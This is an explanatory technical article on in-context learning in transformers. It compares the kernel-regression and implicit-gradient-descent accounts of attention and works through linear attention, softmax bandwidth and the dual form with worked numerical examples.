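# In-context learning described as kernel regression or as implicit gradient descent

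## What is in-context learning, and what are the two ways of describing it?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at a task from examples in its input, with no change to the network's weights. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, do this when a user gives them a few worked examples before a new case. If the prompt (the text the user supplies) reads "great food → blue, rude waiter → green, lovely terrace → blue, cold soup →", a good model continues with "green". Nothing outside the prompt's examples links green to complaints, so the model must have got the link from them.

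The pairs are the in-context examples, written $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its answer. "Cold soup" is the test input, $x_\star$, and the model has to predict its answer.

A network ordinarily learns a task by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During in-context learning, the weights stay fixed. The model makes a forward pass, a run of calculation from prompt to output, and keeps nothing of the task once the prompt is gone. Yet it answers as if it had learned the task. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, asked how a network with fixed weights can learn a new function from a prompt. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, still listed the mechanism as an open question.

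The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. At the time, adapting a model to a new task usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put as many examples as would fit into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and did not change the weights. This is called few-shot prompting. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no examples, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean what happens inside the forward pass, but in a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

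### Attention, with and without the softmax

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, so the model must use attention to draw on the examples when it processes the test input.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) explains attention with a small database of people. Surnames are the keys and first names are the values, so a query for "Li" returns "Mu". If the entry for Li were missing, a database that allowed approximate matches might return the first name stored under "Lipton", the nearest match. Attention also allows approximate matches, but it returns a mixture of all the values, and the better a key matches the query, the more its value contributes.

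In a transformer the queries, keys and values are vectors too. Three matrices of weights, fixed after training, turn the vector at each position into a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. Standard attention, or softmax attention, takes the dot product of the query with every key (multiply entry by entry and add up), exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D})}\, v_i$$

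Here $D$ is the length of the key vectors. Every weight in this sum is positive, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, liken this averaging to a lookup table that can return values between its entries.

Linear attention leaves out the exponential and uses the raw dot products as weights. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, proposed it for speed. The cost of softmax attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, because every query has to meet every key. Without the exponential the sum can be regrouped:

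$$\text{output} = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q = Mq$$

The matrix $M$ does not depend on the query, so the layer can build it one position at a time, adding $v_i k_i^\top$ for each new pair, and then apply it to any query. Its size stays the same however many pairs are added. Katharopoulos and colleagues still divided by a sum of weights, and they passed queries and keys through a function that kept the scores positive. Later researchers dropped the division because it made training unstable, as Wang and colleagues report. This leaves the formula above, in which weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

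### A hidden rule to recover

In-context learning is hard to study with ordinary text because nobody knows everything a language model read in training, and no formula gives the best possible answer to a text prompt. Garg and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems by training transformers from scratch on prompts made of numbers. For each prompt, they drew a hidden list of coefficients $w$ at random, drew some inputs $x_i$, computed the answers with the linear rule $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and put the inputs and answers together in one sequence. The transformer had to predict each answer from what came before it. Because every prompt had a fresh $w$, the network could not do well by storing one rule in its weights and had to work out the rule, or something that worked as well, from the prompt.

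The trained transformers predicted new linear functions about as well as least squares, the optimal method for the problem. Garg and colleagues had similar success when the hidden rule was a small neural network or a decision tree. The set-up made the question testable, because any textbook method also gives a definite number for every such prompt, and researchers can check which method's numbers the transformer's output matches. Akyürek and colleagues used the same set-up, with 40 pairs per prompt and 500,000 training steps. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) starts from a version in which the hidden rules come from a finite pool, and uses ridge regression on the prompt as a reference predictor.

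Two of the textbook methods matter most. Both start from squared error, which for a candidate rule $w$ is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

A gradient step changes $w$ in the direction that reduces this error fastest:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Gradient descent repeats this step, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets its size. If $w$ starts at zero, the first step gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its answer, scaled by $\eta$.

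Ridge regression goes to the end point directly. It minimises $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$, where the second term penalises large coefficients, and the solution has a closed form:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

$X$ is the table with one input per row, $y$ is the column of answers, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, ridge regression is ordinary least squares, provided there are enough examples to determine $w$. The penalty helps when the answers are noisy. If both the noise and the hidden $w$ are normally distributed, ridge regression with the right $\lambda$ has the lowest expected squared error of any method, which is why researchers use it as the benchmark.

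Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, so the hidden coefficient is 2. One gradient step from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ gives $w = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$. A second step gives 1.5, a third gives 1.75, and further steps approach 2. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $10/6$, about 1.67. Stopping gradient descent early and penalising large coefficients both leave $w$ below 2, the value that fits the examples exactly. This is one reason the two methods can be hard to distinguish by their predictions alone.

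### Averaging the answers, or solving for a fit

Kernel methods start by measuring how similar the test input is to each example, which neither method above does. They use a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x'\|^2)$, is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The dot product $x \cdot x'$ is also a kernel, though a less intuitive one, since it can be negative and grows with the size of the inputs.

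Kernel smoothing predicts by averaging the examples' answers, weighted by similarity to the test input:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i k(x_\star, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i k(x_\star, x_i)}$$

Nadaraya and Watson each published this estimator in 1964. Zhang and colleagues point out that it needs no training, and they also interpret it as attention. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are their answers and the query is the test input, the formula has the same form as softmax attention, with the exponentiated dot product as the kernel.

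Kernel ridge regression uses the same similarity scores but solves for the best fit. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, give its prediction as

$$\hat{y} = k(x_\star)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$$

where $k(x_\star)$ lists the test input's similarity to each example and $K$ is the table of the examples' similarities to one another. Smoothing has no counterpart to $K$. It scores each example against the test input and never compares the examples among themselves, so five near-copies of one example get five votes. Kernel ridge regression takes the overlap into account through the inverse. With the dot product as kernel, it gives exactly the predictions of ordinary ridge regression.

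The case of 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 separates the methods once the test input lies outside the range of the examples:

| Method | Prediction at 1.5 (rule gives 3) | Prediction at 4 (rule gives 8) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, $\eta = 0.1$ | 1.5 | 4 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.5 | 6.67 |
| Kernel smoothing, Gaussian kernel | 3 | 3.85 |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.03 | 0.26 |

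Smoothing does best between the examples, but at an input of 4 it cannot follow the rule, because an average of the outputs 2 and 4 always stays between them. Ridge regression gets much closer there because its dot-product kernel assumes that the rule is a straight line through zero. Solving for a fit instead of averaging is not enough, since kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel also solves for a fit, and its prediction at 4 falls almost to zero.

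The term "kernel regression" is ambiguous in the literature because authors use it for both kernel smoothing and kernel ridge regression. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) use it for smoothing in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* uses it for the ridge version, with a kernel that compares whole prompts with one another rather than the examples within a prompt.

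### The two descriptions

In the retrieval description, the model scores how similar the test input is to each example in the prompt. It then predicts an answer by combining the examples' answers, weighted by those scores.

In the learning description, the model fits a rule to the examples during its forward pass, then applies that rule to the test input.

Han and colleagues apply the retrieval description to language models, with the smoothing formula as the model's prediction. They prove that Bayesian inference on a prompt (working out the most likely answer from the examples and prior expectations) approaches kernel smoothing as the number of examples grows, and they report that attention and internal features in language models behave in a matching way. Akyürek and colleagues test the learning description. They hypothesize that the network encodes a smaller model in its activations, the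 temporary numbers it computes on the way to an output, and updates that smaller model as it reads more examples. The $w$ of a linear rule would then exist somewhere inside the transformer for as long as the prompt lasts. If the updates match gradient steps on the examples, this is implicit gradient descent.

People care which description is right because kernel regression sounds like looking something up and gradient descent sounds like learning. A model that only looks things up seems limited by the answers in its prompt and by how well it measures similarity. A model that learns in its forward pass would contain a second learning procedure that nobody wrote, produced as a by-product of training. Brown and colleagues left open a slightly different question in their footnote, which was whether the task is new to the model. A model could recognise a familiar task and then handle its examples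 in either way.

The contrast between fitting and retrieving is less firm than it sounds. Wang and colleagues treat memory as regression, where memorising key-value pairs means fitting a function from keys to values, and retrieving means evaluating that function at a query. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes softmax attention in this framework as fitting a kernel smoother and linear attention as fitting a linear model, so both layers fit a function and both retrieve from it. For some attention layers, the two descriptions of in-context learning are exactly true of the same arithmetic, and whether either is the right one is then partly a philosophical question.

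## How can one attention layer be both a gradient step and a similarity-weighted sum?

A gradient step from zero weights and a similarity-weighted sum of answers are the same product, multiplied out in a different order, and linear attention computes that product. The first step from zero, as before, adds up the example inputs, each multiplied by its answer. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, average the squared error over the $N$ in-context examples instead of summing it, which only divides the step by $N$:

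$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

The prediction for the test input is the dot product of this $w$ with $x_\star$, and the brackets can go in either of two places:

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_\star = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_\star)$$

The left side first sums over the examples to get a list of coefficients, $w$, and then applies $w$ to the test input. The right side uses the dot product of the test input with each example as a similarity score, then adds up the examples' answers weighted by those scores, without computing $w$. The two sides are exactly equal for every prompt and every test input.

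Both descriptions of this formula appear in the literature. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) writes it as a weight change applied to a new input. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (2026) treats the output of the same kind of layer as an average of the existing labels, weighted by the overlap between query and key.

As a numerical example, suppose the hidden rule is $(2,1)$, the prompt contains $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, the test input is $(2,1)$, and $\eta = 1$.

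- As a fitted rule: $w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,2\,(1,0) + 3\,(1,1)\,] = (2.5,\ 1.5)$, and $w \cdot (2,1) = 6.5$.
- As a weighted sum: the similarities are $(1,0)\cdot(2,1) = 2$ and $(1,1)\cdot(2,1) = 3$, and $(2 \times 2 + 3 \times 3)/2 = 6.5$.

The hidden rule gives 5, so the prediction is wrong by the same amount whether we compute it as a gradient step or as a similarity-weighted sum. No learning rate would recover the rule, because changing the learning rate only rescales the coefficients, which point along $(5,3)$ instead of $(2,1)$. For example, setting $\eta = 10/13$ brings the prediction at $(2,1)$ down to 5, but the prediction at $(0,1)$ is then about 1.15, where the rule gives 1.

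The trouble is that the two inputs overlap. If the answers come from a true rule $w_{\text{true}}$, then substituting $y_i = w_{\text{true}} \cdot x_i$ gives

$$w = \eta\,\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)\, w_{\text{true}}$$

so one step recovers the true rule multiplied by a matrix that records how the input coordinates vary together. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, describe the limit of a very long prompt, where the step gives the covariance between inputs and answers (how strongly they vary together). The best linear predictor also multiplies by the inverse of the inputs' own covariance, and a single step from zero leaves that factor out.

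In *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, Goulet Coulombe (2025) explains the same defect in terms of similarity. He shows that least squares is a similarity-weighted sum of the examples' answers, with similarity measured after a change of coordinates that removes the correlations. Raw dot products skip this change, so information shared by two correlated coordinates counts twice. In the example, least squares gives each answer a weight of 1, because $(2,1) = (1,0) + (1,1)$, and predicts $2 + 3 = 5$. The gradient step gives the answers weights of 1 and 1.5.

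The defect disappears when the inputs do not overlap. Wang and colleagues derive linear attention from least squares by assuming that the keys are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles to each other. When this assumption holds, the weighted sum equals the least-squares prediction. With the examples $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to 1$, and $\eta = 2$ to cancel the division by $N$, the weighted sum is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

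### Building the step into a layer

So far this is algebra about gradient descent. Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues connects it to a transformer by giving weights that make a single layer of linear attention carry out one gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues' construction used several layers in sequence for one step.

The construction depends on how the prompt is laid out. Each example takes up one position, and the vector there is the input followed by its answer, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The layer forms keys, queries and values from these vectors, takes the sum that defines linear attention, multiplies it by a further matrix $P$ (the projection matrix) and adds the result to what was already at the position. For answers that are single numbers, the weights are

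$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

where $w_0$ is the rule that gradient descent starts from. The key and query matrices keep the input and blank out the answer, so a query meeting a key gives $x_i \cdot x_\star$. The value matrix does the opposite. It blanks out the input and puts $w_0 \cdot x_i - y_i$ in the answer slot, which is the error of the starting rule on that example. Errors multiplied by dot products and scaled by $\eta/N$ are all that a gradient step needs.

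With $w_0 = 0$, the same two examples and the test input give a prompt of three vectors, $(1,0,2)$, $(1,1,3)$ and $(2,1,0)$, where the final zero is a placeholder for the missing answer. The test position's query has dot products 2 and 3 with the examples' keys, and the examples' values have $-2$ and $-3$ in the answer slot. The layer therefore adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times (-2) + 3 \times (-3)) = -6.5$ to the placeholder, and the test position becomes $(2, 1, -6.5)$. Multiplying that last entry by $-1$, which the final projection of an ordinary transformer can do, gives the prediction 6.5.

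The minus sign is useful because the same layer also updates the positions of the examples, where it subtracts the new rule's prediction from the answer. The first example's answer goes from 2 to $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ and the second from 3 to $3 - 4 = -1$. These are the parts of the answers that the rule $(2.5, 1.5)$ doesn't account for. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that adjusting the answers this way under the old rule gives the same error as updating the rule and keeping the original answers. The layer adjusts the answers without ever storing $w$ explicitly, and another layer could take another step from the adjusted data.

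A query is normally compared with every key, including the one at its own position. If $w_0 = 0$, the placeholder is zero, so the test position's value is also zero and adds nothing to the sum. Any other starting rule would add a spurious term, so von Oswald and colleagues leave the test position out of the keys and values.

Putting each input and its answer at the same position is a strong assumption, because an ordinary prompt puts them at different positions. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore give another construction, in which an earlier attention layer (linear or softmax) uses information about position to copy each answer next to its input. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) describes a more general restriction. Linear attention always multiplies three matrices that all come from the prompt, which makes simpler operations awkward. To multiply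 just two blocks of the prompt together, Hagiwara has to pad the prompt with an identity matrix that carries no information about the task. Constructions of gradient descent also depend on convenient formats, and they prove only that suitable weights exist. Experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches those weights.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reuses the construction to show that, in a linear setting, one attention layer can shift a retrieval-augmented prediction exactly as one gradient step would. The paper presents this as a controlled case, not as a model of real systems, which search for whole documents and use deep, nonlinear language models.

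### Other starting points, other matrices, other losses

Zero is a special starting point. From a general $w_0$, one step gives

$$\hat{y} = w_0 \cdot x_\star + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_\star)$$

In this formula the similarities weight the starting rule's errors instead of the answers, and the weighted sum corrects a default prediction. With $w_0 = (1,1)$ in the running example, the starting rule predicts 1 and 2 for the two examples, which is 1 too low each time. It predicts 3 for the test input, and the correction is $(1 \times 2 + 1 \times 3)/2 = 2.5$, so the final prediction is 5.5. This is closer to 5 than before because $(1,1)$ is a better starting point than $(0,0)$. The gradient step moves the rule to $(2, 1.5)$, which also gives 5.5 for the test input.

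Because $w_0$ is part of the value matrix, it is the same for every prompt. It can encode what the model learned in training to expect of rules in general, but nothing about the rule in the current prompt. The layer can still be described as retrieval, except that it stores how far each answer is from $w_0$'s prediction, and falls back on $w_0$'s prediction for the test input when nothing in the prompt resembles that input.

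Matrices other than those in Proposition 1 also work. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only two products matter: the projection matrix times the value matrix, and the key matrix combined with the query matrix. Tripling one product and dividing the other by three leaves every output unchanged. The learning rate can therefore go in the projection matrix, where it looks like a step size, or in the key and query matrices, where it looks like part of the similarity score.

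A bigger freedom concerns the loss, the quantity that the gradient step is supposed to reduce. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, match an attention layer to one gradient step on an inner-product loss, which rewards predictions for lining up with the answers and has no term for overshooting. For the linear rule here it would be

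$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$$

The inner-product loss has gradient $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$ at every $w$. The squared error has the same gradient at $w = 0$, so a single step from zero gives the same result with either loss. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) also derives linear attention from the inner-product loss. Away from zero, the steps differ. In the running example, the prediction after one step from $(1,1)$ is 5.5 with the squared error and 9.5 with the inner-product loss. The squared error also has a minimum, whereas the inner-product loss can decrease without limit as $w$ grows.

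*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the one-step result to classification, where the answers are categories and the loss is cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the right category a low probability). It again starts from zero weights, but replaces the dot product with an arbitrary kernel. So even if a layer's output equals one gradient step from zero, we can't tell from that alone which loss the step was on. Squared error is a reasonable choice because the task is regression.

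### Why this is not yet an average

Von Oswald and colleagues drew the connection with kernels themselves, in an appendix. Besides attention, each block of a transformer contains a small neural network that processes every position separately. If that network first turns each input $x$ into some richer vector $m(x)$, the attention layer compares $m(x_i)$ with $m(x_\star)$, and the dot product of the two is a kernel $k(x_i, x_\star)$. From zero weights the prediction is then

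$$\hat{y} = \sum_i y_i\, k(x_i, x_\star)$$

once the factor $\eta/N$ is left aside. They describe this as kernel smoothing, cite Nadaraya and Watson for it, and say that taking one gradient step through one attention layer is equivalent to it, with or without the softmax. But they also call the kernel view "limited", on the ground that it comes from looking at one layer alone. In a deeper model, they argue, successive layers can keep adjusting the answers and so work towards minimising an error.

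The word "smoothing" is generous here, because the formula has no denominator. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator divides by the sum of the similarities, which makes its output an average, and the gradient step does not. The difference is large even with two examples:

| Method | Weight on the answer 2 | Weight on the answer 3 | Prediction at (2,1) (rule gives 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, $\eta = 1$ | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
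| Same dot products, scaled to sum to one | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Dividing by $N$ stops the output from growing merely because the prompt gets longer, which Wang and colleagues identify as a cause of unstable training in linear attention. But it cannot replace dividing by the sum of similarities, because that sum depends on the test input and $N$ does not. If the test input doubles to $(4,2)$, the hidden rule gives 10 and the gradient step gives 13. Dividing by the sum of similarities still gives 2.6, because the doubling cancels between the numerator and denominator. For a linear rule, omitting the denominator is an advantage, because the prediction can then fall outside the range of the answers in the prompt.

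The weights can also be negative. At the test input $(1,-2)$ the similarities are 1 and $-1$, so the layer adds half of the first answer, subtracts half of the second and predicts $-0.5$, where the rule gives 0. An average of the two answers, 2 and 3, could not be below 2. A Nadaraya–Watson estimate is undefined here because it divides by the sum of the similarities, which is zero. Goulet Coulombe notes that least squares can also give negative weights, and contrasts this with nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answers of the most similar examples. An example opposite to the test input contributes its answer with the sign reversed, which no nearest-neighbour rule can do. This can still be called retrieval, since the layer combines stored answers according to a match, but it is quite different from the everyday idea of looking up similar cases.

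*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) studies layers designed to run a learning algorithm on the prompt, and proves a separate theorem for each of the two kinds of predictor. One shows that a linear model trained by gradient descent, with every gradient taken at zero weights, gives linear attention, and the other shows that the Nadaraya–Watson estimator gives softmax attention. The paper also tests the linear result in language models with 125 million parameters. The linear attention and gradient descent versions both reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.23.

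*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) shows the equivalence in the opposite direction. It starts with layers that train a small inner model on key–value pairs and shows that they amount to a form of linear attention, even when the inner model has several nonlinear layers. It also reports behaviour that contradicts the usual account of these layers as memories that store and retrieve pairs. Accepting the equivalence with linear attention therefore doesn't require accepting the retrieval account.

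*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against reading too much into the word "kernel". A classical kernel is a fixed function of two inputs. In the formula above, $k(x_i, x_\star)$ still fits that definition because $m$ is applied to each input separately. In later layers of a transformer, attention compares vectors that already contain information from the rest of the prompt, so the similarity between two examples can depend on what else the prompt contains.

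### The dual form of the perceptron

The two ways of bracketing are much older than transformers. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a learning machine that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. It starts with zero weights and changes them only when it makes a mistake. On misclassifying $x_i$ it adds $y_i x_i$ to $w$. After training, $w$ is therefore a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by the number of times $\alpha_i$ that the machine got it wrong. The class of a new input is the sign of

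$$w \cdot x_\star = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_\star)$$

The left side is the primal form, in which the machine consists of weights, and the right side is the dual form, in which it consists of stored mistakes that are compared with each new input. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964) made the connection in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*. Their method classified a new point by adding up functions centred on the training points, now called kernels. They proved that the perceptron can be understood as a case of this method, so their convergence theorems covered it too. When the inputs appear only inside dot products, another kernel can replace the dot product, letting the machine learn nonlinear boundaries.

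Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) revived the idea for modern networks in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, and said plainly that none of the mathematics was new. They wrote it for whole weight matrices and in the vocabulary of attention. Each gradient step on a linear layer adds to the matrix an error signal $e_t$ multiplied by the input $x_t$ that the layer was processing, so after training

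$$W x_\star = W_0 x_\star + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x_\star)$$

The last term is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. It has the same form as the formula for one gradient step from a general starting point, but Irie and colleagues sum over all the network's training data, whereas in-context learning uses only the prompt.

They computed the dual form for small networks, which meant recording every input to every layer. A network that learned to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy had 384,000 stored pairs per layer. For each test image, they added up the attention weights by digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total was the right one 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When it was wrong, the largest total in the last layer matched the network's mistaken answer 60% of the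 time and the true digit 21%. In a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, a phrase about an ironclad warship drew the most attention to training passages about other warships. The weights in the dual form therefore carry some information about why a network answers as it does. They also leave a lot out, as the 85% match on correctly classified images shows, because this analysis ignores the error signals that the weights multiply.

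In another experiment, the network learned digits and then pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. This would usually be described as forgetting the digits. The dual form fits the same network and predicts the same errors, but it keeps every digit in the sum and attributes the errors to faulty matching. For example, an image of a "1" was classified as a "3" because it also resembled training pictures of dresses, which had the label 3.

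The dual form is not unique either, as Irie and colleagues note. In the running example, the coefficients $(2.5, 1.5)$ came from $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$. The examples $(1,0) \to 5$ and $(0,1) \to 3$ would have given the same coefficients, and so the same prediction for every test input. The weights alone therefore don't determine which examples the layer is "retrieving" from.

The order of multiplication does affect how fast a layer runs. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* borrows the terms primal and dual for two ways of computing its layers, and reports that training ran more than five times faster in the dual form. The dual form requires more arithmetic, but it consists of large matrix multiplications, which the hardware does especially well.

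Dai and colleagues applied the dual form to in-context learning in 2022 and called the process implicit fine-tuning. Ren and Liu object that the resemblance was largely formal, because this account did not specify which loss the supposed gradient descent was reducing or on what data. Proposition 1 specifies both for its own construction, with squared error as the loss and the pairs in the prompt as the data.

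## What does the softmax change?

The softmax supplies the denominator that the gradient step lacks, so the output becomes an average. A transformer layer usually runs several attention calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds up the results. Each of these calculations is an attention head. With the same keys, values and query vector as before, one softmax head predicts

$$\hat{y} = \mu\,\frac{\sum_i \exp(\omega\, x_i \cdot x_\star)\, y_i}{\sum_j \exp(\omega\, x_j \cdot x_\star)}$$

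The trained weights affect the prediction through two numbers, the key–query scale $\omega$, which multiplies every dot product before the exponential, and the output scale $\mu$, which multiplies the result. When $\mu = 1$, the prediction is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with kernel $\exp(\omega\, x \cdot x')$.

In the running example, the prompt contains $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, and the test input is $(2,1)$. The dot products are 2 and 3, so with $\omega = 1$ the answers get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and the head predicts 2.73. The hidden rule gives 5, and linear attention gave 6.5. Changing $\omega$ doesn't help much. The prediction is 2.5 at $\omega = 0$ and 2.99 at $\omega = 5$, and it can never reach 3 because it is a weighted average of 2 and 3.

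What $\omega$ does control is the bandwidth, which is how far an example can be from the test input and still count. To see this, write the dot product in terms of distance:

$$x_i \cdot x_\star = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x_i\|^2 + \|x_\star\|^2 - \|x_i - x_\star\|^2\right)$$

If all inputs have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every example and cancel between the numerator and denominator. The remaining weight is $\exp(-\tfrac{\omega}{2}\|x_i - x_\star\|^2)$, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $1/\sqrt{\omega}$. Equivalently, *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the bandwidth as the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores before the exponential. As the scale $\omega$ grows, the weight concentrates on the most similar examples and the head behaves more like a nearest-neighbour rule, as *Cubit* (2026) points out.

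If the inputs differ in length, longer ones get extra weight. This happens in the running example, where a true Gaussian kernel with the same bandwidth would predict 2.62 instead of 2.73.

A trained head can also replace the number $\omega$ with a matrix, so that some directions count more than others. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, see this as attention's main difference from the classical estimator, which measures similarity by distance alone. Attention learns its measure from the answers it has to predict. For in-context learning, these are the answers in the training prompts, and the matrix is already fixed when a new prompt arrives.

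The output scale $\mu$ loosens the limit on the range but doesn't remove it. Setting $\mu = 1.83$ makes the head predict 5 at $(2,1)$, and the possible predictions run from 3.66 to 5.49. But the head predicts 5.27 at $(4,2)$, where the rule gives 10, and 4.58 at the origin, where the rule gives 0. Rescaling helps more when the prompt contains both positive and negative answers, because it then stretches the range in both directions.

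### How training sets the bandwidth

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, worked out what bandwidth a softmax head should learn. They considered families of hidden functions that share only a maximum steepness (their Lipschitz constant) and a level of noise in the answers. They fixed the output scale at 1, so the prediction is always a weighted average of the example answers and only the matrix that compares inputs is learned. They showed that training this matrix amounts to choosing the bandwidth of a Nadaraya–Watson estimator.

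Widening the window averages over more examples, which cancels more noise but mixes in answers from places where the function has a different value. Collins and colleagues proved that the optimal window narrows as the functions get steeper and widens as the noise grows. If every training function is constant, the best window is infinite and the head should average all the answers equally, but if the functions change very abruptly, the head should use only the nearest example.

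They also proved that a head trained this way works on new functions of similar steepness, and that it performs worse when the steepness changes. So the bandwidth reflects something the model learned about tasks in general, much as the starting rule $w_0$ did in the gradient-step construction. Linear attention can't learn a window like this, because multiplying all its dot products by a constant leaves the relative weights unchanged. For linear rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space, Collins and colleagues found that the best matrix ignores the other directions.

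Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, studied inputs on a curved surface in a higher-dimensional space, like points on a globe. They constructed a transformer whose earlier layers compute the squared distance from the test input to each example and whose last layer applies a softmax to those distances. Its output exactly equals kernel smoothing with a Gaussian kernel, even when the inputs have different lengths. In transformers they trained on smooth functions, the last layer's attention scores closely followed the Gaussian kernel in plotted examples with 8, 16 and 32 examples per prompt. This correlation is good evidence about the shape of the attention weights, but a test of the model's predictions would be stronger evidence.

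Their error bound shows how the number of examples needed grows with dimension when a method relies on similarity alone. With enough training tasks, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error for functions of bounded steepness shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the dimension of the surface. Halving this error takes 4 times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. The dimension of the surrounding space doesn't affect this rate. A method that assumes a linear rule needs far fewer examples if the assumption is correct, so a softmax layer trained on linear rules would benefit from a way to become linear.

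### Two averages that subtract to a gradient step

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that softmax layers with at least two heads learn to approximate gradient descent. They trained single layers of softmax attention with different numbers of heads, starting from random weights and running for 500,000 steps. Each prompt contained 40 examples of a hidden linear rule. The inputs had five coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the noise in the answers had variance 0.1.

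The layer could learn full matrices, but in every case they settled early into a simple pattern. The matrix comparing inputs became a multiple of the identity, and the matrix producing the output passed on only the answers. Each head therefore reduced to the formula at the start of this section, with its own $\omega$ and $\mu$. He and colleagues call each head a kernel regressor, in the sense of kernel smoothing.

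Training a single head gave $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$. With two heads, one had $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other had both signs reversed. The second head gives the most weight to the examples least like the test input, then subtracts their average answer. With four heads, one had weights near zero and two together played the part of the negative head, so the layer computed the same predictor as with two.

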